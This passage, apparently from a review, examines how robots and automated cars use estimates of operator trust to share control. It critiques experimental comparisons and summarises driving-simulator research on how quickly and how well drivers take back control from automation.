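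In a second experiment, each participant worked with this robot and with one that always tried to do the task alone. The researchers excluded two of the 20 participants for their behaviour during the session, such as inattention. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Average trust, measured on a 14-question scale, was 50.7 after working with the trust-aware robot and 44.9 after working with the other (p = 0.034). It was 44 before participants worked with either robot.

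The threshold of 0.73 follows almost entirely from the scoring. If $r$ is the chance that the supervisor lets the robot try a hard object, trying earns on average

$$r\,(0.75 \times 3 - 0.25 \times 4) = 1.25\,r$$

and asking earns 1, so the robot should try only if $r$ is above 0.8. Since $r$ is 0.94 when trust is high and 0.43 when it is low, it reaches 0.8 when the probability of high trust is 0.73. This is the same threshold that the full calculation gives, although the full calculation also counts the future benefits of building trust. So the robot in effect asks for help when it expects more than a one-in-five chance of an interruption. Trust matters here only as a way to predict interruptions, and a designer could try to predict them more directly, for example from the outcomes of the last few hard objects.

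The scoring also treats two nearly identical events differently. The team gets 1 point if the robot asks for help and nothing if the supervisor interrupts, though the supervisor ends up collecting the object by joystick either way. If an interruption also earned 1 point, trying would be worth $1 + 0.25r$, which is always more than asking, and the best robot would ignore trust. Designers have good reason to prefer a request, because a supervisor who must be ready to interrupt has to watch the robot closely. But the trust-aware robot's advantage depends on how much more a designer values a request than an interruption.

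The comparison robot was the best one that ignored trust, but by a small margin. In the first experiment, people interrupted 18.5% of attempts at hard objects, so trying was worth 1.02 points on average and asking was worth 1. If they had interrupted more than 20%, the same calculation would have produced a robot that always asked for help with hard objects. The experiment didn't include such a robot, which would have been as cautious as possible without estimating anything.

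The size of the improvement is also hard to explain. Given the rates from the first experiment, a robot that always tries should score about 76 over the 40 objects in a block, as should one that always asks for help with hard objects. If nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail, no policy can average more than about 81. The trust-aware robot should therefore gain at most about 5 points on average, but the medians differ by 15. People may have interrupted the comparison robot more often in the second experiment. Luck may also have contributed, because random failures alone give one person's score a standard deviation of about 14 points per block.

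A simpler explanation for the rise in trust is that people probably saw fewer failures, because the trust-aware robot asked for help with some of the hard objects. It was no better at picking them up. Practice can also raise trust, but the order of the two robots varied, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The higher rating is well calibrated if it reflects confidence that the robot would ask for help at the right times, but it is over-trust if people came to think that the arm was more skilful.

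### Adding a second task

Mangalindan and Srivastava gave supervisors a second task, keeping a cursor inside a moving ball, and had the robot estimate their trust in it and their engagement in that task. With a difficult object, the robot asked for help when engagement was low, which suggested that the supervisor was watching the robot instead of the ball. The robot stopped when it asked, so the supervisor could finish tracking before taking the joystick. When engagement was higher, the robot asked only if trust was below a threshold, which fell as engagement rose.

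Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted the model to 11 people and tested the robot on five others. The robot estimated trust from interruptions and tracking performance, without asking for ratings. The median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always tried the task alone, and interruptions fell from 23 to 16. They report no significance test, and five people are too few for a convincing one. Even if all five had scored higher with the new robot, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.06, and they claim an improvement only for most of the five.

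Fewer interruptions don't necessarily mean less manual work, because the supervisor also has to take the joystick after every request. The results can't be attributed to the trust estimate alone, since the robot also used engagement. Comparing this robot with one that asked for help only when the tracking score dropped would show how much the trust estimate added.

### Copying people's choices and softening their commands

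The 2015 experiments by Saeidi and Wang tested whether their rule, which compares trust with self-confidence, divides control the way people do. They report that it captures people's allocation pattern. A rule that makes the same choices as the operator saves them from switching modes, but it doesn't change whether the human or the robot is in control at each point.

Matching people's choices does not necessarily improve them. Saeidi and Wang tested their algorithm for improving those choices only in simulation, where a simulated person adapts as the designer's equations specify. Real operators might resist the change or take control back.

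The crane study by Broad and colleagues used the robot's trust in the operator, a different quantity from the one tested in the other experiments. Some of the drop in controller effort it found is expected from basic mechanics, since moving a load along the same path at half speed requires a quarter of the acceleration. Slowing every operator by the same amount would also reduce effort, so the benefit of adapting is the reduction that remains after matching the average speed.

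Low effort is also an indirect measure of what the designers wanted. *Mutually Stabilized Correction in Physical Demonstration*, a project that includes a crane task and involves two of the same researchers, aims to share control of potentially dangerous machines with a person. A crane that barely moves takes little effort to control and may be safe, but it does little work. A fuller test would also count collisions and measure delivery time.

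### Separating the estimate from the response

In four of these experiments, the robot acted in real time on its estimate of the operator's trust. The last column of the table below gives a comparison robot that could be used to test whether the estimate was necessary.

| Study | People analysed | Effect on performance | Effect on opinion | Useful comparison that needs no trust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
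| Xu | 46 | Weak, in rankings only | Clear in rankings, for the mild version | Slow down after every intervention |
| Li and Zhang | 16 | More successes, fewer commands | Higher on all five ratings | Keep autonomy at 0.9 and send the same messages |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | 18 | Higher score | Higher trust | Ask for help with every hard object, or with the next four after a failure |
| Mangalindan and Srivastava | 5 | Higher score, no test | None reported | Ask for help when tracking gets worse |

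Xu's baseline was the fairest, since it could learn and differed from the other robots only in the trust response. Comparison with it also gave the weakest evidence that responding to trust improved performance. The larger gains came from comparisons with robots clearly disadvantaged by a fixed level of autonomy based on early distrust or by having no way to ask for help. The size of a gain depends heavily on the robot it is measured against, but the tasks and responses differed too, so these results don't prove that trust estimates are useless.

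The studies that blend commands have the same problem. The conditions compared in *Reconciling Conflicting Intents* and in the tests of Saeidi's force-feedback handle differed in more than the trust estimate.

None of these experiments separates the benefit of estimating trust from the benefit of the robot's response. In three of the four, the robot responds cautiously, by slowing down or asking for help. Li and Zhang's robots usually became more independent instead, refusing more instructions as trust rose. Their study would therefore need a comparison robot that was equally independent from the start.

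A *yoked control* would separate the effect of timing the robot's caution by inferred trust from the effect of the caution itself. Suppose the cautious mode came on for one participant at 40, 95 and 150 seconds. The next participant's robot would become cautious at the same times, whatever that participant did. Both robots would be cautious for equally long, but only the first would respond to its own partner's inferred trust. If people did better with the first kind of robot, the timing would have helped. A third robot that responded only to interventions could test whether trust in particular was responsible.

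That experiment would need more people than any of the four had. If each person tries both robots, 46 participants give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, while 16 give the same chance only if the difference is about 0.75. The difference between well-timed and badly timed caution is probably smaller than the difference between caution and no caution. If it were 0.3 standard deviations, the study would need about 90 people, and more if it also compared several triggers.

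## Evidence on whether trust is the right signal for handing over control

A robot could estimate its operator's trust perfectly and still hand over control at the wrong moment, because the operator may trust it too much or too little. The main argument for using trust anyway is that people act on it, so a robot that knows how much its operator trusts it should be able to predict when the operator will take over. A robot that ignores this wastes effort on work the operator won't let it finish.

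### Predicting an override

Suppose the gravel car gets round 95% of bends by itself, and the passenger gets round 80% when they steer from the start. A nervous passenger sometimes grabs the steering halfway through a bend, and then gets round only 60%. If this happens on one bend in ten, car and passenger together get round 91.5%. If it happens on half the bends, they get round 77.5%. When the passenger would override the car on more than about 43% of bends, letting them steer from the start works better, even though the car is the better driver by itself.

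Mangalindan and colleagues' robot arm followed the same logic when it asked for help with objects its supervisor was likely to take over. Here, as with that arm, trust is useful only if it predicts overrides better than the operator's other beliefs and signals that are easier to measure.

### Trust and self-confidence

The idea that trust drives reliance owes much to Muir's studies of process control. According to Xie, Bodala and colleagues in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, people in these studies gave more reliable automation higher trust ratings and then used it more. Muir published one of the later experiments with Moray in 1996. A 2021 attempt to replicate it with a simulated pasteuriser failed, according to FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.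 That attempt concerned how trust develops, so it casts more doubt on models of changing trust than on the link between trust and use.

Lee and Moray's first model (1992) predicted trust from a plant's performance and its faults. In 1994 they added self-confidence, after finding that people's use of automatic control was strongly correlated with the difference between the two. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation as

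$$U_k = \phi\,U_{k-1} + A_1\,(T_k - S_k) + A_2 B + \varepsilon_k$$

$U_k$ is the percentage of automatic control, $T_k$ is trust, $S_k$ is self-confidence, $B$ is the person's standing bias about manual control, and $\varepsilon_k$ is random variation. The first term represents habit, since people tend to repeat what they did last time.

Suppose two passengers both rate their trust in the gravel car at 70 out of 100, but one rates their self-confidence at 50 and the other at 90. With invented weights ($\phi = 0.7$, $A_1 = 0.4$ and 10 points for personal bias), the first passenger ends up leaving the car in control 60% of the time and the second about 7%, but a rule based on trust alone would treat them the same.

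Because of habit, people's use of a robot also lags behind changes in their attitude. If the first passenger's self-confidence suddenly rose to 90, their use of the car would fall from 60% to 44%, then 33%, then 25%. A robot that inferred their attitude from their use would take several steps to register the full change.

People who control several robots at once also act on low trust. *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied operators who directed a swarm in a search for targets. The operators chose the swarm's headings themselves, left this to a search algorithm, or worked under a scheme that switched control between them and the algorithm when performance declined. They changed the autonomy level when their trust in the swarm was low, which fits the argument for using trust as the signal. They also preferred less autonomy in general,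 which looks more like Lee and Moray's bias term. Trust may therefore help a robot predict that its operator wants a change, but not how much autonomy the operator would accept afterwards.

Williams, Yuh and Jain tested whether the difference between trust and self-confidence is enough. They recruited 367 people online to guide a penguin around obstacles with a mouse over ten rounds, and kept the data from 340 after removing those who didn't seem to be trying. Before each round the player could switch on an "automation assistant", which in fact only multiplied their mouse movements by a number between 0.7 and 1.5. After each round the player rated their trust in the assistant and their self-confidence. The researchers then fitted a model in which each is either high or low:

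| Trust | Self-confidence | What the difference predicts | Chance of using the assistant in the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Unclear | 51% |
| Low | High | Not used | 10% |
| High | Low | Used | 50% |
| High | High | Unclear | 89% |

Subtracting one rating from the other gives similar results for the first and last rows, although their fitted chances are far apart. Williams, Yuh and Jain also cite a signal-detection study in which people relied on a system they trusted less than themselves.

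Williams, Yuh and Jain compared the two approaches by calculating how often each gives a higher score to a round in which the player used the assistant than to one in which the player didn't. The difference in ratings was right 58% of the time and the fitted model 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. That gap probably overstates the model's advantage, because the model has 152 adjustable values and the researchers scored it on the same players they had fitted it to, although a separate check found little overfitting. The model also uses a player's earlier choices. Lee and Moray's full equation does too, through its habit term, but the version in the comparison had neither habit nor bias. Williams, Yuh and Jain say this measure can't show which part of their model made the difference.

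The two rows for low self-confidence call for caution. The model infers trust mainly from whether the player uses the assistant, but unconfident players used it about half the time regardless of the trust level the model assigned them. The data therefore provide little evidence that the labels "low trust" and "high trust" match what these players felt. In the players' own ratings, high trust did go with high use. The safest conclusion is that trust predicts reliance well among people who are confident in their own skill, and that a robot needs information about a person's self-confidence to determine when trust is a reliable predictor.

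### What the operator thinks the robot wants

Trust leaves out more than self-confidence. In 2019, Xie and colleagues asked 400 people online whether to let a simulated drone choose where to search for targets, make maps or fight fires. Participants could choose the locations themselves, but lost points for doing so. Some drones chose locations with more targets and a higher risk of failure, while others chose safer ones. Participants rated how capable the drone was, how inclined it was to take risks and how much they trusted it overall.

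Among the 200 participants whose partner was supposedly a robot, average trust followed

$$T = 0.21 + 0.42\,C + 0.18\,R$$

where $C$ is how capable the drone seemed and $R$ is how willing it seemed to take risks, both from 0 to 1. The decision to leave the drone in control depended on the same two ratings, but the effect of $R$ reversed with the participant's own taste for risk. The fitted equations give these values for a drone of middling capability ($C = 0.5$):

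| | Drone seems cautious ($R = 0.2$) | Drone seems to like risk ($R = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Chance that a cautious participant leaves it in control | 81% | 60% |
| Chance that a risk-taking participant leaves it in control | 48% | 77% |

Average trust rises from the first column to the second, but cautious participants become less likely to leave the drone in control. The trust equation doesn't distinguish cautious participants from bold ones, so their own trust may not have risen with the average. Even so, a robot that used the average relationship would wrongly expect cautious participants to delegate more.

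A model that used only overall trust fitted the decisions 82 points worse than one that also used capability and intention, on a standard score where a gap of 10 counts as strong evidence. Trust still improved the fit, since removing the part of it that capability and intention didn't explain worsened the score by 37 points. Xie and colleagues told the other 200 participants that a person was controlling the drone, although the same software was making the choices. These participants reported more trust but did not delegate significantly more often.

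This result also counts against replacing trust with a success rate. The gravel car might cross every land bridge safely at 20 km/h with a passenger who wanted to cross at 5 km/h. The car would have succeeded every time by its own standard, but its success rate would leave out what the passenger's reluctance shows about how they wanted to cross.

### Control changes the trust it depends on

*Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* compared a robot share of control of 0.2 with one of 0.8. The 24 participants trusted the robot more at the higher share, and the average tracking error fell from 2.16 cm to 0.83 cm. Across both conditions, people who tracked less accurately trusted the robot less (r = −0.56), a correlation that accounts for about 32% of the variation in trust.

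Each person appears in that correlation twice, once at each share, so much of it may come from the difference between the two conditions, even if people didn't notice their own errors. The program also knew the exact curve, and the researchers acknowledge that people may simply have been comfortable with better performance. Either way, changing the robot's share of control changed the quantity that a trust-based rule would use to set that share.

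Dividing control by inferred trust can lock in an early guess when the robot steers well. Suppose the passenger's trust drifts towards $0.2 + 0.7\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the car's share of the steering, and the rule sets $\alpha$ to 1 if estimated trust is at least 0.5 and to 0.2 otherwise. A passenger who starts at 0.55 ends up at 0.9 with the car fully in control. One who starts at 0.45 ends up at 0.34 and does most of the steering, even though the car and road are the same. The initial difference of 0.1 is smaller than OPTIMo's average error, so an estimation error could lead to these different outcomes for two passengers with the same initial trust.

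Failures lower trust, which supports using it as a signal for handing over control. Desai and colleagues (2012) had people take a robot through a slalom course while doing other tasks. Participants could switch between letting the robot drive itself and driving it with some protection against collisions, and the researchers occasionally made the robot turn the wrong way. Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues (2013), in *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation*, report that trust dropped in that study when the robot was unreliable.

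Mason and colleagues' study shows how far people may follow a robot's bad advice. Twelve people drove a small robot through mazes taped onto tarpaulins, walking beside it while a tablet showed them which way to go. An experimenter secretly chose the directions. The advice was good on the first and last runs. On one of the two middle runs it gave a needlessly long route, and on the other it led to a dead end or a loop before getting back on course.

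Most people rated their trust above 7 out of 10 after the first run. Of those who got the dead-end advice next, all but one followed it, although the mazes were easy enough to solve by eye. Overall, participants ignored only 38 of 514 directions, partly because the robot's advice adapted as soon as they strayed. Trust dipped during the bad runs and recovered by the end, but neither the dip nor the increase in ignored directions was significant. The study had few participants, and they risked only a slow walk across a tarpaulin, so it can't establish how often people would follow bad advice with a real vehicle. It does show that people may follow bad advice they could have checked, and Mason and colleagues think high trust after the first run was the likely reason.

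### When trust and competence disagree

The most serious objection is that a rule based on trust can pick the worse driver. Suppose the car steers whenever trust is at least 0.7, and take two situations with the same passenger:

| | Car gets round | Passenger gets round | Trust | Who steers | Failures per 100 bends | Failures with the better driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-trust | 60% | 80% | 0.9 | Car | 40 | 20 |
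| Under-trust | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | Passenger | 20 | 5 |

The trust rule doubles the failures in the first situation and quadruples them in the second. If the two situations are equally common, the rule averages 30 failures per 100 bends. Having the passenger steer all the time would average 20, and choosing the driver by coin toss would average about 21.

These cases are chosen to make trust look bad, and real trust does contain some information about competence. Suppose that half the road suits the car (95%) and half doesn't (60%), and that trust falls on the right side of the threshold with probability $q$. The rule then averages

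$$30 - 17.5\,q$$

failures per 100 bends. It beats a passenger who always steers once $q$ is above 57%, which isn't a demanding standard. But if the car is the better driver on 90% of the road, the simplest alternative is to let it steer all the time, which gives 8.5 failures per 100. To beat that, trust has to be on the right side of the threshold 87% of the time. The better the robot gets, the more accurate the operator's trust must be before it is worth consulting.

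An alternative to using trust is to measure whether the human or the robot is better at the task. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, lists assigning each function to the most capable agent as one of the traditional strategies for dividing work between people and machines. Saeidi and Wang's rule has the same aim and compares objective scores for the robot and the person.

Competence is harder to measure than the table suggests, though. If the car and the passenger each drive ten bends, the standard error of the difference between 60% and 80% is itself 20 percentage points. It takes about 40 bends each to halve that. And the passenger may not choose bends at random, as in the gravel trials, where some people took the steering just before the ditch. The following numbers are invented:

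| | Easy bends | Hard bends | Share of hard bends in their record | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 95% | 75% | 80% | 79% |
| Car | 90% | 50% | 10% | 86% |

The passenger is the better driver on both kinds of bend, yet has the worse overall record because they take over where the driving is difficult. If the car compared overall records, it would take the steering away from the passenger on the hard bends, where the car itself fails half the time. Comparing the two drivers separately on each kind of bend avoids this mistake, but it requires a way to classify bends in advance and enough attempts by both drivers at each kind. Collecting those attempts makes the driving worse, because the worse driver has to keep driving some of the bends.

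### Using trust without letting it pick the driver

One reply to the objection is to use trust only within limits set by measured competence. The car steers if its success rate is more than 10 percentage points higher than the passenger's, and the passenger steers if theirs is more than 10 points higher. Otherwise, trust decides. This rule gives control to the better driver in both cases in the table on over-trust and under-trust. If the measurements are accurate, misplaced trust causes at most 10 extra failures per 100 bends. There is also little reason to go against the passenger's preference when the two drivers are about equally good.

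But competence limits don't stop people from taking over the steering. In the under-trust case the car now drives, and if the passenger overrides it on half the bends, the pair gets round 77.5% of all bends, as in the first example. That is slightly worse than if the rule had left the passenger in control. A competence limit works as intended only if something also reduces the overrides.

The second reply is to use the gap between trust and competence as a warning and to choose the driver by other signals. In the over-trust case the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.3, so the passenger needs to see the car's failures. In the under-trust case the gap is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45, so the passenger needs to see its successes.

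Trust ratings and success rates are on different scales, so the size of these gaps means little until the car has a baseline for the person's ratings. If this passenger once gave a rating of 0.6 when the car was getting round 80% of bends, they might rate everything 0.2 lower. Correcting for that would make the gap in the under-trust case −0.25. A gap no larger than OPTIMo's average error could also be noise.

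A person can make a poor decision about control even when their trust matches the machine's reliability. A passenger may correctly trust a car to get round 90% of bends but still insist on steering because they think they manage 95%, when they actually manage 80%. Williams, Yuh and Jain therefore argue that a system should help people judge their own ability as well as the machine's. Xie and colleagues make a similar point about the robot's intentions, which a person can misjudge even if their overall trust is about right.

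The third reply is to choose who steers by competence and use trust only to set how the handover is done. The 95% car would still steer through the bends with a passenger whose trust in it is 0.5, but it would slow down, announce each handover earlier and show its planned path. Xu's cautious mode already does part of this, since it changes how the robot drives without taking the steering from anyone.

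There is some evidence that people can override a robot less when it shows or tells them what it has inferred. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a joystick to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling with a robot arm. The arm inferred which object the person wanted and helped them reach it. All the shared-control versions used the same method to infer the goal and combine the person's commands with the robot's, but some also displayed or spoke the inferred object. With this feedback, people's goals and the robot's matched better, and people made fewer corrections.

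The more detailed display, which showed the robot's confidence in every possible object, did not consistently improve the match or people's trust. About half the participants (52%) preferred it for the shelves, but in the more cluttered sorting task 48% preferred a single box around the most likely object. A program that inferred trust from corrections alone would probably have recorded a rise in trust in the feedback versions, even though the only change was that people could see the robot's goal.

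If control goes to the more competent driver, the passenger may not have agreed to that. Someone who will have to answer for an accident has a reason to want to steer, even if they are the worse driver. That reason is stronger on an empty gravel loop than on a road where their mistakes would hurt other people. An estimate of trust is a poor way to respect it, because the passenger may not know the estimate exists and can't correct it. If permission is what matters, the car should ask for it or treat a press of the steering button as a refusal. Any handover also requires the passenger to be ready to steer at that moment, which neither trust nor competence indicates.

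### Telling the operator how good the robot is

A robot can also leave the decision to its operator and supply better information. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested this with 155 people online. Each participant took a simulated robot across a grid with obstacles, debris that knocked it off course and craters that ended the mission. They could switch at any time between driving by hand and letting the robot drive.

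In some missions, a sentence above the map showed the robot's confidence, for example "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". The program simulated the mission 100 times beforehand and turned the results into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants saw a random label instead, and some had a robot that chose its moves at random half the time.

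The published formula for the score behind the label is

$$\text{score} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{G/L}} - 1$$

where $G$ is the average contribution of the simulated missions that ended with a positive reward and $L$ that of the missions that ended with a negative one. $L$ is never positive, so neither is $G/L$, and the score never falls below 0, which counts as "fair". Participants with accurate reports did see "bad" and "very bad", so the program must have used some other version.

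The researchers measured how people divided control as

$$\frac{\text{robot's moves} - \text{participant's moves}}{\text{robot's moves} + \text{participant's moves}}$$

The measure of how the driving was shared is +0.5 when the robot makes 15 moves and the participant makes 5. People gave the robot significantly more of the driving when its label was "good" or "very good" than when it was "bad" or "very bad". Missions failed less often with accurate reports than with none (p < 0.0001), although people also abandoned more missions.

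Accurate reports did not significantly raise participants' ratings of the robot's capability (p = 0.06) or reliability (p = 0.25), while better driving by the robot raised both by about one standard deviation. This does not establish that people can divide control well without any change in trust, because participants rated their trust only once per set of four missions. If a "good" label raised it before one mission and a "bad" label lowered it before the next, the two changes would have cancelled out. The experiment does show that a designer can improve the division of control without the robot estimating anything about its operator.

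People also followed random labels, so an inaccurate label can mislead an operator who would otherwise have judged the robot by its driving. Even a robot accurately labelled "good" may be worse than the operator, because the label rates it against a fixed standard. In the over-trust case, the passenger would need to know that the car gets round 60% of bends and that they get round 80% themselves.

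Conlon and colleagues noticed that people still let the robot drive in some missions with poor labels, and suggested looking for a bias towards automation. The scoring could also explain this. Participants started each mission with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for every move they made by hand. Crossing the grid by hand took roughly 30 moves, which would leave about 2 points, the same as giving up. Letting the robot drive the whole way would score higher on average if its chance of success was above 40%.

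The reports in this experiment came before each mission, and the missions were short. The researchers warn that on a longer task such a report would soon be out of date. If the gravel car announced 95% at the start of a lap and mud then covered the camera, a passenger who still relied on that figure would be over-trusting the car.

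## Simulator studies of handing control back to an inattentive human

A passenger who gets round 80% of bends when steering all the time will probably do worse on the first bend after the car has driven itself for twenty minutes. Comparing success rates doesn't account for this, because it assumes the passenger can steer equally well at every moment. Most of the evidence on what happens when a human takes back control comes from driving simulators.

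### What people lose while the machine works

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used examples from industrial plants and flight decks to argue that automating the easy parts of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how hard and when to act. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect and set the process swinging around its target, and then can't easily tell whether a fault or their own corrections are causing the swings. A takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, so it requires more skill than usual from an operator whose skills have faded.

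Operators also lose track of the current state of the process, and it takes time to recover. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the plant. Watching a screen is a poor substitute, because even highly motivated people can't attend for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Requiring a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

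Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If the gravel car's steering slowly developed a pull to the left, the program could stay on course by steering further and further right, and the passenger wouldn't feel the pull until taking over. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. They then studied how people coped after it failed. Slower decisions were associated with low *situation awareness*, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. People's awareness also depended on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the low awareness was a shift from actively working things out to passively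 receiving information. The experiment concerned decisions, whereas a driver also has to get hold of the controls and use them well.

### From the warning to the first action

A takeover in a car has about five steps. The driver notices a warning or a hazard, looks at the road, works out what is happening and what to do, gets hands and feet to the controls, and steadies the car. The steps can overlap, since a driver may grab the wheel before understanding the situation.

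Published takeover times vary widely, partly because researchers stop the clock at different steps. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They counted the time until the driver first braked, steered or pressed a button, which leaves out steadying the car. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, and the averages for single conditions ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also compared conditions within the same study:

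| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | Significant |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s | Significant |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 s | Significant |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Warning by sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
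| Being able to anticipate the warning | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model in which each factor multiplies the time. For a driver in a highly automated car who is doing a visual task and gets an urgent warning by sound, their equation reduces to

$$\text{time} = 2.15 \times 1.26^{\,d} \times 1.20^{\,r} \times 1.59^{\,c}$$

in seconds, where $d = 1$ if the driver is holding a device, $r = 1$ if other road users affect the manoeuvre, and $c = 1$ if the situation is not urgent. A driver with a phone in hand and a car alongside would take about 3.3 seconds, and about 5.2 seconds if there were no urgency.

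Part of the delay is the time it takes to move the arms. Zhang and colleagues cite their own finding that getting back into a driving posture from another task takes longer than perceiving and processing the warning. They therefore recommend a mounted display over a handheld one wherever takeovers can be urgent.

Drivers given more time take longer to resume control because they use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A long takeover time may therefore mean that the driver is slow, or only that there was no reason to rush, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short average shouldn't necessarily be a design target.

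### Warnings of five and seven seconds

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, studied drivers who had a little more time. BMW employees sat in a simulator while the car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway. They searched for symbols on a screen and had been told that the system was flawless and would warn them if it needed help. After about 14 minutes, the car ahead swerved aside to reveal a crash, and the warning sounded at the same moment. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would reach the crash, and half had seven. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without a warning sound.

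With five seconds of warning, drivers who braked did so after 2.1 seconds on average, and those who steered did so after 2.3 seconds. With seven seconds, the averages were 3.1 and 3.7 seconds. Drivers used about one of the two extra seconds to decide and had the other left for the manoeuvre. A car that starts braking 2.1 seconds into a five-second warning has about 97 metres left and must slow at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time. A car that starts braking 3.1 seconds into a seven-second warning has 130 metres left and needs only 4.3 m/s².

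The takeovers were rough in both groups. Peak acceleration averaged 6.8 m/s² with five seconds and 5.7 m/s² with seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 m/s² for people driving by hand. Three people in the five-second group came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes, so some successful takeovers could have ended in a collision if a car had been in the blind spot.

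The groups were small, with 15 and 13 people after exclusions and only 5 and 8 in the comparison groups. The difference in acceleration between the two warnings was not significant, so the experiment is better evidence that takeovers are rough than that a seven-second warning makes them smoother. Participants were also told that the system was flawless, which gave them a reason to trust the car completely. More sceptical drivers might have looked up from the screen more often.

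### The slowest drivers

Average takeover times hide the slowest drivers, who should worry a designer most. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the car, then resume control when prompted, without any emergency. Drivers who were reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) gives the range as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 63 metres in the shortest of those times and 857 metres in the longest.

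The slowest driver, who took 25 seconds to take over, might have been faster with an obstacle ahead. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, cites a review that found a median delay of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds when drivers had no time pressure, depending on what they were doing. That accounts for only a small part of the 25 seconds.

The spread of takeover times matters as well as the average. Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a lognormal curve, which has the long right-hand tail typical of reaction times. About 2% of takeovers would then last longer than seven seconds, so a driver given seven seconds' warning once a day would take over too late seven or eight times a year. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation rise together (r = 0.82), so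 conditions that slow the average driver probably lengthen the tail too. Their data understate the problem because the averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the results to set a safe warning time.

### How long the steering stays unsettled

A driver can have their hands on the wheel without being in control of the car. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied the minute after drivers took over from the automation on a simulated motorway. In one drive, the automation switched off every six minutes, whatever the driver was doing. In another, it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. Drivers then steered for at least a minute before the automation came back on. Forty-six people completed the study, and the results cover 37 of them.

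For about ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers hardly corrected the steering, yet the car kept its lane well, probably because it was already pointing the right way. Drivers then made a burst of corrections and the car wandered much more. Both took until about 35 to 40 seconds after the handover to settle. At 70 mph, a car covers about 300 metres in ten seconds and more than a kilometre in 35. A program that judged the takeover by lane position alone would have rated it best during the period when drivers were hardly steering.

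Merat and colleagues conclude that drivers resumed control better after the regular switch-offs, when their gaze was steadier and their lowest speed was higher (29.5 against 26.5 metres per second). The evidence on steering is weaker. Lane position did not differ significantly, and although drivers made significantly more small steering corrections after the regular switch-offs, which Merat and colleagues read as better control, more corrections usually indicate a more demanding drive. A safer conclusion is that drivers were slow to settle in both cases and less attentive after switch-offs triggered by their looking away.

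### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

Evidence is mixed on whether situation awareness links watching the road to taking over well. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) summarizes several earlier results. Clark, McLaughlin and Feng found that drivers with lower awareness took longer to press a button to request control. Jia, Huang and Du found that higher awareness didn't always shorten the takeover itself, especially in complex situations. Agrawal and Peeta found that prior awareness had no significant effect on collision risk or the quality of the driver's path, but mental stress made both worse.

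Some of the disagreement may come from confusing a reflex, such as pressing a button, with a full takeover, which also requires a decision. A driver who sees three hazards may need longer to choose a response than one who sees only the nearest. Researchers also measure takeover quality in several ways, including peak acceleration and how close the car comes to a collision. A driver who brakes very hard may do badly on the first measure and well on the second. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) therefore reviews takeover performance alongside takeover time and the time available.

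### Whether trusting drivers take over worse

Drivers who trust the automation more watch the road less. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a simulator study, higher trust was associated with less attention to monitoring. In *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation*, drivers with high trust spent more time watching videos, while those with low trust scanned the road more often and reported a heavier workload. The relationship is consistent enough that the review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* lists eye tracking as a way to measure trust.

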